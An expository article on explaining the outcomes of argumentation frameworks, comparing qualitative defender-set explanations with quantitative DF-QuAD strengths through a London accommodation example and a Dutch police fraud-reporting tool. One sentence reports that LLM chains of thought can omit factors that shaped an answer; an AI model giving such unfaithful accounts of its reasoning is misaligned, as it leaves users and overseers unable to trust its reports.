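# Explaining the outcomes of argumentation frameworks: qualitative and quantitative explanations compared

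## Argumentation frameworks, their outcomes and what it means to explain them

An argumentation framework models a debate as a graph. Each node is an argument, and an arrow from X to Y means that X attacks Y. A rule called a semantics determines from the arrows alone which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. Some versions add arrows for support, and some give each argument a numerical strength instead of selecting which ones to accept. Computer scientists have used these frameworks to recommend films, schedule jobs on machines and check factual claims. The frameworks are attractive because they offer an orderly way to draw conclusions from real information, which is incomplete and contradictory.

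Those conclusions often affect people, who may want to know the reasons for them. A qualitative explanation identifies the arguments responsible, such as an objection to a loan application that no other argument countered. A quantitative explanation assigns each argument a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. Judging either kind requires knowing exactly what a framework computes and what an explanation of it should achieve.

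### Dung's framework

Nearly all of this work goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), in which Phan Minh Dung tried to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The paper opens with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the enemy government for the failure to negotiate, because it refuses to recognise their own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. If the exchange stopped there, neither could claim victory. But the first person then adds that the enemy government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it and so defeats the reply.

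Formally, a framework is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs, where (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. An argument's role depends only on what it attacks and what attacks it, so its wording doesn't affect the calculation.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. An argument X is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. This is the basic sense in which S defends X. An argument can also defend X indirectly, by defending one of X's defenders. A conflict-free set is admissible if every member is acceptable with respect to it. The empty set is trivially admissible.

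Dung then defined several kinds of extension, which are sets of arguments worth accepting. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one, though it may be empty, as it is when the framework's only argument attacks itself. The grounded extension is more cautious and can be built in rounds. The first round accepts every argument that has no attackers. Each later round adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, until a round adds nothing new. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In the quarrel, the first round accepts the terrorism charge because no argument attacks it, and the second adds the opening complaint because the terrorism charge defends it.

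Grounded and preferred semantics can give different results when arguments attack each other in a circle. The textbook example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, and there are no other attacks. There are two preferred extensions, one for each view of Nixon. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so none can be accepted in the first round.

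When a framework has several extensions, an argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one of them and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all. Under preferred semantics, both Nixon arguments are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted. (Dung applied the two words to whole semantics, calling preferred semantics credulous and grounded semantics sceptical. Later authors mostly apply them to single arguments.) Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is a weaker condition than membership of the grounded extension. If both Nixon arguments attack an argument X, and X attacks Y, then Y belongs to both preferred extensions, because each contains a Nixon argument that defends Y by attacking X, but the grounded extension remains empty.

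### Where to stay in London

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, give an example that is convenient for comparing explanations because it is small enough to check by hand. Someone needs cheap, quiet accommodation in London. The options are the Imperial College student residence, which is both cheap and quiet; the John Howard Hotel, which is neither; and the Ritz, which is quiet but expensive and fully booked. Their example represents the case for the residence as a framework of seven arguments.

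| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Choose the student residence | none |
| B | Why not the John Howard Hotel? | A |
| C | Why not the Ritz? | A |
| D | The John Howard is not quiet | B |
| E | The Ritz is not cheap, and nor is the John Howard | B and C |
| F | The Ritz has no free rooms | C |
| G | London has good public transport | none |

The grounded extension is {A, D, E, F, G}, and computing it takes two rounds. The first round adds D, E, F and G, because nothing attacks them. The second adds A, because the arguments already accepted defend it against its two attackers, B and C. D and E attack B, and E and F attack C. B and C can never be added, because nothing attacks D, E or F and so nothing can defend B or C.

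The choice of semantics makes no difference here. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has exactly one extension, which is both grounded and preferred. For a finite graph, this condition means that the attacks form no loops, which is true of the seven arguments. So {A, D, E, F, G} is also the only preferred extension, and credulous and sceptical acceptance coincide.

B and C are only questions, but if we remove D, E and F, they are enough to defeat the argument for the student residence. Under Dung's rules, any unanswered attack defeats its target, however weak the attack is. This standard is sometimes right, since a single unanswered proof of an alibi should defeat a prosecution. It seems too harsh for choosing a room, which is one reason researchers moved from accepting or rejecting arguments to assigning them strengths.

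### Giving arguments a strength

*How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) defines a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that assigns each argument a base score. The base score is an argument's initial strength, which does not depend on its attackers or supporters. It might reflect the authority of the argument's source or votes from website users. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength, usually between 0 and 1, from the base scores, attacks and supports.

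One widely used gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It works in two steps, which Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out in full. Take an argument with base score b, whose attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ. The attackers combine into a single number:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

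The same formula combines the supporters into a number *s*. *a* is 0 if an argument has no attackers, and *s* is 0 if it has no supporters. The formula also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Each extra attacker moves *a* closer to 1 but never past it, and a single attacker of strength 1 is enough to make *a* equal 1.

The difference between a and s then moves the base score:

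- if a ≥ s, the final strength is b − b × (a − s)
- if s > a, the final strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − a)

An argument's strength moves from its base score towards 0 if attack outweighs support, and towards 1 if support outweighs attack. The difference between attack and support is the fraction of that distance the strength moves.

If all seven arguments in the accommodation framework have a base score of 0.5, D, E, F and G stay at 0.5 because they have no attackers. B has two attackers of strength 0.5, so a = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the strength of B is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. C also has two attackers of strength 0.5, so its strength is also 0.125. The attackers of A are B and C, whose combined attack is 1 − 0.875 × 0.875 = 0.234375, so the strength of A is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.234375 = 0.3828125.

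| Argument | Base score | Attackers' strengths | Combined attack | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F, G | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 (D), 0.5 (E) | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 (E), 0.5 (F) | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 (B), 0.125 (C) | 0.234375 | 0.3828125 |

This graph contains no support. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, the 2016 paper by Rago, Toni and colleagues that introduced DF-QuAD, gives an example with support, based on a real engineering question about whether a building's management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Two arguments support the management system. The first is that it saves energy, and the second is that elderly occupants need simple settings. Three objections attack the second argument. With every base score at 0.5, the objections combine to 0.875 and reduce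 that argument to 0.0625, while the energy argument stays at 0.5. Together the two supporters come to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9375 = 0.53125, which raises the management system from 0.5 to 0.765625. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5 and loses.

The older QuAD algorithm gives exactly the same two results for the ventilation question, but adding one very weak supporter to an argument with overwhelming attackers and no other supporters can raise its strength from 0 to a comparatively high value. DF-QuAD has no such jump. With a base score of 0.5, a combined attack of 1 and a new supporter of strength 0.01, the argument's strength rises from 0 to 0.005. This makes the result easier to explain, because it is hard to justify a huge effect from a tiny cause.

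In the student residence example, A is in the grounded extension, but its strength of 0.383 is below both its initial 0.5 and the strength of G, the irrelevant remark about public transport. A defended argument therefore does not regain all the strength it lost. D and E, each with a strength of 0.5, are too weak to reduce B's strength to zero, and B's remaining 0.125 still weakens A. In Dung's framework, by contrast, a successful counterattack cancels an attack completely.

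How much the DF-QuAD strengths differ from the grounded extension depends on the base scores. Baroni and colleagues treat a plain Dung framework as a QBAF with no supports and every base score at its maximum. If every base score in the table is set to 1, DF-QuAD gives A, D, E, F and G a strength of 1 and B and C a strength of 0, which matches the grounded extension. The base score of 0.5 is a modelling choice that represents having no view about how good each argument is. Someone who is quite sure that the Ritz is full should give F a higher base score.

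The formula is also a choice. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) lists several gradual semantics that use one function to combine the strengths of attackers and supporters and another to adjust the base score. One of them, the quadratic energy semantics, adds up the strengths and then moves the base score by the fraction x²/(1 + x²), where x is the size of the difference between total support and total attack. In the accommodation framework, this gives B and C 0.25 each and A exactly 0.4. The ranking is the same as before but the figures differ, so the third decimal place of 0.383 has little significance.

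When a graph has no loops, one pass from the unattacked arguments upward computes every strength. With loops, the calculation has to repeat until the values converge. In some known examples they never do, so the strengths are undefined.

### Why an outcome is not yet an explanation

Suppose a student asks why the program picked the residence. "Because A belongs to the grounded extension" is true but useless as an explanation. Fan and Toni object more generally that Dung-style semantics identify good sets of arguments, whereas a person usually asks why one particular argument is good. Saying that the argument belongs to a good set is not a relevant answer.

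The example supports them. The seven arguments have 26 admissible sets, counting the empty one. Ten contain A, and five of those also contain G, which neither attacks nor defends anything. The grounded extension contains G too. It correctly omits B and C, which are defeated, but these are the objections that D, E and F answer. Someone who sees only {A, D, E, F, G} cannot tell what purpose most of these arguments serve. Nor can they tell that E alone would be enough, since it attacks both hotels, or that D and F together would be enough without E. To address this, Fan and Toni offer sets of defenders as explanations.

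The number is no better as an explanation. An argument with no attackers and a base score of 0.3828125 would end with the same strength as A, and so would an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.234375. A strength of 0.383 can therefore belong to a contested argument with a good defence or to an uncontested one that was not very convincing to begin with. It also doesn't show which arguments lowered A's strength or which raised it, as attribution scores aim to do. Nor is it enough to decide whether to take the room, because DF-QuAD has no threshold for acceptance. The residence is chosen only because the two rival hotels have lower strengths, at 0.125 each.

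The table of calculations above may be a complete explanation for a framework of seven arguments. A framework with several hundred arguments would produce several hundred such rows, all correct, and a person refused a loan would be entitled to ask for something shorter. Most of the problem is deciding what to leave out and whether what remains still gives a true picture.

### Systems that argue, and arguments about other systems

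The framework's role in the system being explained matters. In the survey *Argumentative XAI* (explainable AI), Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) call an explanation intrinsic when that system itself reasons with arguments. One of their cases is a film recommender that compares arguments for and against each film. It did not recommend *Hulk* to a user named Ana because an undefeated argument attacked the recommendation, and showing her that argument can explain the decision.

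A post-hoc explanation starts from a system that contains no arguments, such as a neural network or a scheduling program, and builds a framework to represent it. Sometimes the representation is exact. Čyras and colleagues describe a scheduling method in which every possible assignment of a job to a machine becomes an argument, and the attacks encode the constraints. An inefficient schedule corresponds exactly to a set of arguments in which one attacks another, and that attack shows which two jobs should swap machines. Other frameworks only approximate the system, for instance by keeping the dependencies between variables in a probabilistic model but dropping the probabilities. According to the survey, the boundaries between the categories are not always clear.

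The student residence example could fit either case. A program that constructs arguments A to G, computes the extension and books the place it supports is reasoning with arguments. Another program might choose the residence by adding up the ticks in a table of three places and two criteria. Someone could still present that choice with the same graph, and it would look just as convincing, but the program would never have used D, E or F.

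*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the true reasoning of the system it explains. A familiar example of unfaithful explanation is the chain of thought that a large language model can write before it answers. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that such chains leave out factors that affected the answer.

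Systems that reason with arguments have an advantage here. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, even call explanations drawn from them faithful by definition. That seems right for the graph and the full calculation, which are what the system computes, but it is less obvious for a summary. An explanation that mentions only E, or reduces the role of D to one number, leaves out information, so its agreement with the calculation has to be checked case by case. With a post-hoc framework, errors can arise both in how the framework represents the model and in how the explanation represents the framework.

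### What an explanation should achieve

Printing the whole calculation would satisfy faithfulness, but it would conflict with the other aims, most directly with selection, which requires an explanation to contain what is relevant and leave out the rest. Fan and Toni derive selection from an old idea in the philosophy of science, that to explain a belief is to give one's justification for it. If G contributes nothing to the justification of A, it should not appear in the explanation of A. Čyras and colleagues list a similar property, relevance, alongside two others that have been proven for some argumentative explanations: existence, meaning that there is always an explanation, and correctness, meaning that the explanation establishes the status of the argument in question.

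Relevance in this sense is a minimum requirement for an explanation. D, E and F are all relevant to A, but a person may want only one of them in the explanation.

Theorems can't establish whether a person understands an explanation. Someone who understands it should at least be able to say why the outcome came about and have some idea of what would have changed it. In 2021 Čyras and colleagues found that researchers had studied the formal properties of argumentation frameworks thoroughly, the properties of explanations drawn from them much less, and the properties that concern users hardly at all, with a few exceptions on trust and on how much a reader can take in. They thought that some of these questions would need experiments with people. This gap matters for comparing qualitative and quantitative explanations because much of the case for each rests on what readers supposedly find natural.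 Some people prefer reasons and others prefer numbers, and it takes empirical study to find out which group ends up better informed.

Justified trust is a more defensible goal for explanations than the greater trust that developers often hope for. It means relying on a system when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. An explanation that persuades people regardless of whether the system is right raises trust without justifying it. Yin, Miller and colleagues cite recent studies in which systems that recommended first and explained afterwards led users to fix on the recommendation, either following it too readily or dismissing it without much thought. They propose showing several hypotheses side by side, with the evidence for and against each. In their made-up medical example, where every argument starts at 0.5, an anti-viral drug and antibiotics tie at 0.40, a bronchodilator scores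 0.31, and the doctor decides. The tie makes it hard to follow the system blindly. This is a position paper, though, and it reports no test of whether doctors would decide better.

Contestability is the most demanding goal. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to automated decisions the right "to contest the decision". Leofante and colleagues argue that for this right to mean anything, a system must provide explanations, let the person give grounds for an objection, give the two sides a way to exchange these, and be able to change if the objection is good. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* that providing an explanation is only part of what contestability requires.

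Leofante and colleagues use the example of a bank with three rules: someone with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, the continuously employed get a loan, and everyone else is refused. Suppose an applicant has a job but took parental leave. An explanation that scores the features of the application would identify the career break as the reason for the refusal, and the applicant could object to that. Seeing the rules would give the applicant more grounds to object, because the bank treats every break as a gap in employment, with no exception for parental leave, and the applicant could challenge that policy as biased. The bank could then correct the first rule. A regulator could make the same complaint without referring to any particular applicant, and would then be contesting the model rather than a single decision.

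It is a good example, but it supports less than the paper's title, which claims that contestable AI *needs* argumentation. The bank uses plain if-then rules, and showing the applicant those rules is enough to let them contest the decision without any argumentation framework. More generally, a person who sees the steps of the reasoning can object to a step, while a person who sees only a score for each input has less to object to. The authors belong to an argumentation research group at Imperial College London, as does Toni, who also co-wrote the accommodation example, the DF-QuAD papers and the survey. These ties are a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the field's optimism about its own suitability.

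Contesting the choice of student residence shows an advantage and a limitation of argumentation frameworks. Suppose someone objects to E because the Ritz is running a half-price offer. The objection is added as a new argument H that attacks E. E then drops out of the grounded extension, but D still attacks B and F still attacks C, so A stays in and the choice stands. Under DF-QuAD, with H at 0.5, the strength of E falls to 0.25, B and C rise to 0.1875, and A falls from 0.383 to about 0.330. The objector can see which arguments the objection affected and why it didn't change the choice. However, E contains two claims, one about each hotel, and the offer refutes only the one about the Ritz. The graph doesn't represent the separate claims within an argument, so the sound point that the John Howard is expensive also loses its force unless someone notices and splits E in two.

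## Choosing student accommodation: explaining an accepted argument by its defenders

Fan and Toni keep irrelevant remarks, such as G about public transport, out of an explanation by admitting only arguments that defend the topic argument, which is the argument being explained. Here the topic argument is A, the choice of the student residence. D answers B, the question about the John Howard Hotel; F answers C, the question about the Ritz; and E answers both.

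### Which arguments defend A

Under Fan and Toni's definition, an argument X defends an argument Y if any of these conditions holds:

- X and Y are the same argument
- X attacks an argument that attacks Y
- X defends some other argument, and that argument defends Y

This is weaker than Dung's notion of defence, because D counts as defending A here by attacking B, even though it does not attack C. The definition picks out every argument that helps A, even if that help is not enough to defend A in Dung's sense.

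Admissibility takes care of "enough". Fan and Toni call a set related admissible if it is admissible and has a member, its topic, that every member defends. An explanation of A is a related admissible set with A as its topic. G attacks nothing, so the only argument it defends is itself. {A, E, G} is a perfectly good admissible set, but it is not an explanation of A. The explanations are the five admissible sets that contain A but not G. (Whether people would leave G out too is a question for experiments.)

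Five explanations are more than anyone asked for, so Fan and Toni sort them by size:

- A minimal explanation has the fewest arguments.
- A compact explanation has no smaller explanation inside it.
- A maximal explanation has the most arguments.
- A verbose explanation has no larger explanation around it.

| Explanation of A | Type | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| {A, E} | minimal and compact | Choose the residence because neither hotel is cheap. |
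| {A, D, F} | compact | Choose the residence because the John Howard is not quiet and the Ritz has no free rooms. |
| {A, D, E} | none of the four | Choose the residence because neither hotel is cheap, and the John Howard is not quiet either. |
| {A, E, F} | none of the four | Choose the residence because neither hotel is cheap, and the Ritz has no free rooms anyway. |
| {A, D, E, F} | maximal and verbose | Choose the residence for all of these reasons. |

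Every minimal explanation is compact, but a compact explanation can be larger than a minimal one. For example, {A, D, F} has one more argument than {A, E}, but it is still compact because removing D would leave B unanswered and removing F would leave C unanswered.

There can also be more than one largest explanation. Suppose the only objection to the residence is the question about the John Howard, and there are three replies: the hotel is noisy, it has closed for the winter, and a wedding party has taken all its rooms. A closed hotel can't be full of wedding guests, so the closure and the wedding attack each other and no explanation can contain both. One largest explanation combines the noise with the closure, and another combines the noise with the wedding. All the reasons for A, taken together, may therefore be inconsistent. Fan and Toni work through a framework with the same structure.

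### Building a dispute tree

Fan and Toni compute explanations using dispute trees, which Dung, Kowalski and Toni developed earlier. A dispute tree represents a debate between two imaginary players, a proponent who puts forward the topic argument and an opponent who objects. The opponent must raise every attack in the graph against each of the proponent's arguments, while the proponent may give at most one reply to each objection.

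For the residence, the proponent opens with A. The opponent raises A's two attackers, B and C. The proponent can answer B with D or E and picks D, and can answer C with E or F and picks F. Nothing attacks D or F, so the opponent has no further move and the tree is complete.

A tree is admissible if every objection has a reply and no argument appears on both sides. This one passes. Its defence set, meaning all the arguments that the proponent used, is {A, D, F}. Different replies would have produced three other admissible trees:

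| Reply to B | Reply to C | Defence set |
|---|---|---|
| D | F | {A, D, F} |
| D | E | {A, D, E} |
| E | F | {A, E, F} |
| E | E | {A, E} |

Fan and Toni's central theorem is that the defence set of any admissible tree for A is an explanation of A, and that every explanation of A contains the defence set of some admissible tree for A. An explanation can contain more than a defence set because the proponent gives just one reply to each objection in a tree. No single tree here can use D, E and F together, so {A, D, E, F} is an explanation but not the defence set of any tree.

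An argument's dispute forest contains all the admissible trees for that argument. A tree with the smallest defence set in the forest gives a minimal explanation, which here is {A, E}. A tree gives a compact explanation if no other tree's defence set is a proper subset of its own. {A, E} and {A, D, F} are therefore compact, but {A, D, E} and {A, E, F} are not, because both contain {A, E}.

Fan and Toni build the largest explanations by merging trees, which they allow only if no argument belongs to the proponent in one tree and to the opponent in another. All four trees for the residence are compatible, and merging their defence sets gives {A, D, E, F}. The trees for the closed hotel and the wedding party are incompatible. If the proponent replies that the hotel has closed, the opponent brings up the wedding, the proponent repeats that the hotel has closed, and the exchange continues forever.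 The tree is infinite but still admissible, and its defence set contains only two arguments.

The forest grows quickly. Ten objections with three unattacked replies each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 admissible trees. Any one tree yields an explanation, but finding a minimal explanation this way means comparing all of them.

The definition of defence also has a small flaw, because the chain from a defender to A can run through arguments outside the set. For example, the half-price offer at the Ritz, H, attacks E. If we add an argument J, that the offer has expired, J attacks H and so defends E. E defends A, so J counts as a defender of A. {A, D, F, J} is then an explanation of A, even though J defends A only through E, which is not in the set.

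Minimal and compact explanations never contain such idle members, but the largest ones can. If D and E also attacked each other, {A, D, F, J} would be a verbose explanation by definition, but merging trees would produce {A, D, F}. This contradicts Fan and Toni's theorem about merged trees, for which they give only a proof sketch. Requiring every link in a chain of defence to belong to the set would exclude J and make the two results match in this example.

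### How short is the shortest explanation?

{A, E} is the shorter compact explanation partly because E combines two claims in one argument, while D and F contain one claim each. The student gets two facts about hotels from either explanation. If E were split into two arguments, one for each hotel, there would be four compact explanations with three arguments each, and all four would be minimal.

Fan and Toni found a version of this problem when they extended their method to assumption-based argumentation, in which each argument is a deduction from rules and assumptions, and attacks target the assumptions. In their example, which has the same attacks as the accommodation graph, {A, E} contains fewer arguments than {A, D, F} but rests on two assumptions instead of one. Counting arguments therefore can't determine which explanation is simpler, because that depends on whether a reader prefers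 fewer arguments or fewer assumptions.

Another of their examples shows that a minimal explanation can fail to explain a preference. The example leaves out the Ritz and adds a third criterion, being nearby, which both the residence and the John Howard meet. The objection to the residence rests on the assumptions that it is not nearby and that it has no advantage over the hotel. Any one of three replies defeats the objection and so gives a minimal explanation: the residence is nearby; it is cheap and the hotel is not; or it is quiet and the hotel is not. "Because it is nearby" answers the objection, but it is an odd reason to prefer the residence to a hotel that is also nearby.

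### Labelling every accepted argument

Liao and van der Torre (2020), in *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, attach an explanation to every accepted argument at once. Their explanation semantics produces ordinary extensions in which each argument carries a label, and the label is the set of arguments that explains it. They begin with principles that a good labelling might satisfy and then ask which of them can hold together. Four matter most here:

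- Acceptance: the label contains only accepted arguments.
- Direct defence: the arguments in the label attack every attacker of the labelled argument.
- Indirect defence: starting from the label and repeatedly adding whatever the collected arguments defend, one eventually reaches the labelled argument.
- Minimality: no smaller part of the label would pass the test of indirect defence.

One of their constructions, direct explanation, labels each accepted argument with all the accepted arguments that attack one of its attackers. For the residence, A gets the label {D, E, F}, which is the verbose explanation without A itself. D, E, F and G get empty labels because nothing attacks them.

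The two approaches give different explanations when defences get longer. With H and J in the graph, Fan and Toni's verbose explanation becomes {A, D, E, F, J}, a flat list in which J looks like one more reason to choose the residence. Under direct explanation, A keeps the label {D, E, F}, and E gets the label {J}. A reader can follow the labels back and see that J matters only because it protects E. However, A's own label no longer gives the full explanation.

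The only minimal label for A is the empty set, which looks absurd at first. But starting from the empty set, the test of indirect defence rebuilds the grounded extension, which includes A, so the empty set already passes the test. Liao and van der Torre prove that the same holds for every argument in the grounded extension.

This makes more sense for frameworks that leave a choice open. In the larger version of the Nixon diamond, both arguments about Nixon attack X, and X attacks Y. The minimal label of Y is the pacifist argument in one preferred extension and the opposing argument in the other, so the labels show which choice Y's acceptance depends on. The accommodation framework leaves no choice open, so a minimal label provides no such information. This won't satisfy a student who wants to know why the program picked the residence.

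Without minimality, however, the other three principles don't exclude irrelevant arguments. They would permit {E, G} as a label for A, because G, the remark about transport, is accepted and E deals with both objections. Minimality would remove G, but it also removes every real reason. Direct explanation avoids this dilemma only because its construction never includes G. Testing minimality against direct defence would work better here, because it would leave {E} or {D, F}, which are the compact explanations with A removed.

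### What the defenders leave out

The set {A, E} contains only a recommendation and a statement about hotel prices. The English reading joins them with "because", but nothing in the set shows why the prices matter. They matter because someone asked about the hotels, but the set leaves out B and C. A reader can work out the connection when there are only seven arguments about London accommodation, but in a medical or legal dispute, a list of rebuttals without the objections could be hard to follow.

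Fan and Toni concede that trees are arguably more comprehensive, but think that a set more directly answers why an argument is accepted. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) later offered both options, with a short "lean" explanation for people who don't care how the system reached its decision and an "argumentative" one, a dispute tree, for those who do. In one example, a financial adviser recommends bonds, and the lean explanation is that bonds meet the client's goals of stability and low risk. In the argumentative explanation, an opponent questions whether bonds meet each goal and the proponent shows that they do. Since the lean explanation can be taken directly from the tree, a system could show the reasons first and the objections on request.

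Other methods restore the objections in different ways. Liao and van der Torre (2023), in *Defense semantics of argumentation*, record each defence as a triple of the defended argument, its attacker and the defender. The residence has four such triples, because D and E each defend it against B, and E and F each defend it against C. *Question-Based Explainability in Abstract Argumentation* presents explanations as parts of the original graph, which keeps the arrows visible. Trees with a proponent and an opponent are also still used, for instance in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025).

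A short explanation also doesn't show how well the conclusion would survive a challenge. A student who sees only {A, E} might expect the half-price offer at the Ritz, which defeats E, to change the recommendation. The verbose explanation would have shown that D and F were also available as defenders. This is a strong reason for someone who wants to contest a decision to prefer the verbose explanation, or at least to have access to it.

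A rejected argument has no explanation under this method, because it belongs to no admissible set. Someone who had hoped to stay at the Ritz could not use the method to learn why C failed. In *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, Fan and Toni explain a rejected argument by finding the smallest sets of arguments, or of attacks, whose removal would make it admissible. In their hotel example, the only criterion is quiet and nobody answers the question about the Ritz. The residence then fails, and the explanation is either C or the attack from C to A. In the original graph, their method would explain B's failure by {D, E} and C's by {E, F}.

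Getting a rejected argument accepted can require removing several arguments but only one attack. If B and C attack both A and each other, both would have to be removed for A to be accepted, but deleting just B's attack on A is enough, because B then defends A against C. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, also object that, in practice, when arguments share parts, removing one often destroys others built on it. Dispute trees can also help explain rejected arguments. According to the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a maximal tree in a graph without loops can show which arguments someone would have to counter to get a rejected argument into the grounded extension.

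An explanation shows only that an argument belongs to some admissible set, which amounts to credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. In the Nixon diamond, the argument that Nixon was a pacifist attacks its only attacker, so it defends itself and is its own explanation. The same is true of the argument that he was not a pacifist. Someone who asked about only one of them would get an explanation that looks as good as the one for the residence, and would not learn that the opposite conclusion has one too.

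Finally, these methods do not rank D, E and F. Suppose the student had checked that the Ritz was full and had noticed the noise at the John Howard in person, but had taken the prices from an old guidebook. {A, E} would still be the minimal explanation, even though it would depend entirely on the guidebook. Fan and Toni compare explanations only by which arguments they contain and how many. Liao and van der Torre suggest that a semantics for ranking arguments could also rank explanations, but leave this to future work.

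## Dutch police fraud reports: explaining why a conclusion is accepted or rejected

Fan and Toni use an argument's defenders to explain why it is accepted, but people who ask for an explanation have often had a claim rejected. Both outcomes occur in a system that the Dutch police use for reports of online trade fraud, such as when someone buys a phone from a web shop and never receives it. The system uses argumentation to work out whether the facts could amount to fraud.

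### What the police use now

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register describes the tool in an entry titled *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*. The entry, last updated in November 2025, lists the tool as in use since September 2019. The tool is part of the existing online form for reporting a crime. It extracts basic facts from the report, such as whether the person paid, and asks the person to confirm them. If the facts don't yet settle whether fraud could be involved, it asks for more. It then advises the person to continue with the report or to do something else, such as contacting a legal help desk. Anyone can still file a report against this advice, and the police process every report regardless of the tool's conclusion.

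This is almost certainly the system that Borg and Bex write about, although researchers use other names for it. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* gives "de slimme keuzehulp" (roughly "the smart choice aid") as the Dutch name of the police's Intelligent Crime Reporting tool. ALGOPOL (2021), a research project on algorithms in policing, describes that tool as a system for assessing reports of online trade fraud. The register credits the police and Utrecht University, where Borg and Bex work, and lists "argument logic" as the method.

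According to the register, the tool can explain which legal rules led to a question and why another wasn't needed. The entry doesn't mention explanations of the advice itself. Borg and Bex offer a way to produce those, but in 2024 they were still investigating how to implement it at the police, and a study with citizens and police analysts was still to come. So although the police use the argumentation system daily, they may not use these explanations of its conclusions.

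### From a complaint to an argument

Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code defines fraud. According to the English translation in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (Scheffers, 2026), the offender must intend to benefit unlawfully and must use a false name or identity, cunning tricks or "a web of fabrications". This must induce someone to surrender property, provide a service or information, or take on or cancel a debt. The article doesn't mention parcels or web shops, so the system needs rules that connect its terms to facts that a complainant can report. Borg and Bex wrote nine such rules for their example, which are inspired by the law but differ slightly from those in the real system.

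| Rule | If | Then usually |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the seller delivered and the product seems fake | the product is fake |
| R2 | the seller did not deliver and gave no contact details | the delivery will not arrive |
| R3 | the seller did not deliver and gave false contact details | the delivery will not arrive |
| R4 | the seller did not deliver and gave genuine contact details | the delivery may still arrive |
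| R5 | the buyer paid and the product is fake | it is fraud |
| R6 | the buyer paid, the seller did not deliver and the delivery will not arrive | it is fraud |
| R7 | the buyer paid and the delivery may still arrive | it is not fraud |
| R8 | the buyer paid and the product does not seem fake | it is not fraud |
| R9 | the buyer did not pay | it is not fraud |

The word "usually" makes these rules defeasible, meaning that they hold in general but can fail in a particular case. The police use a variant of ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments by applying rules to facts and then to the conclusions of earlier rules. An argument can attack another by contradicting a conclusion the other draws from a defeasible rule, by contradicting a fact the other relies on, or by showing that one of the other's rules doesn't apply in this case. The system therefore derives the attacks, which Dung's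 framework takes as given, from the contents of the arguments.

Suppose someone pays a web shop for headphones, but nothing arrives and the address on the site belongs to a bakery. R3 leads to the conclusion that the delivery will not arrive, and R6 leads from there to fraud. Nothing supports the opposite conclusion, because R7 requires a delivery that may still arrive, R8 a product that doesn't seem fake, and R9 a buyer who didn't pay. The argument for fraud has no attackers, so it belongs to the grounded extension. If the address had been genuine, R4 would have applied instead of R3, and R7 would have led to "not fraud".

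### Explaining both outcomes

To explain why an argument is credulously accepted, Borg and Bex take one extension that contains it and list the arguments in that extension that defend it, directly or through a chain. An explanation of sceptical acceptance needs one such list for every extension. For the student residence, the only list is {D, E, F}. Fan and Toni's explanations are a special case of this scheme, in which any admissible set can serve as the extension.

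Listing defenders gives an empty explanation in the headphones case, because nothing attacks the argument for fraud and it therefore has no defenders. Borg and Bex prove that the list is empty only when an argument has no attackers, and they suggest that an application should then tell the user that there was no conflict. To explain a conclusion rather than an argument, they give an argument that leads to it as well as that argument's defenders. For the headphones, the explanation therefore contains only the argument for fraud: the buyer paid, nothing came, and the seller's contact details were false.

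The distinction between conclusions and arguments matters when the facts are in dispute. For example, the buyer's account may contradict itself about whether the shop gave any contact details, though any details the shop gave were false. One preferred extension then contains the argument from missing details, and the other contains the argument from false details. Fraud is sceptically accepted even though neither argument is, because each extension contains an argument for it.

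For a rejected argument, the explanation lists the direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not attack. In the accommodation example, this gives the same sets as Fan and Toni's removal method, {D, E} for the John Howard question and {E, F} for the Ritz. A list for one extension without the argument is enough to explain why it isn't sceptically accepted, but explaining why it isn't credulously accepted requires a list for every extension.

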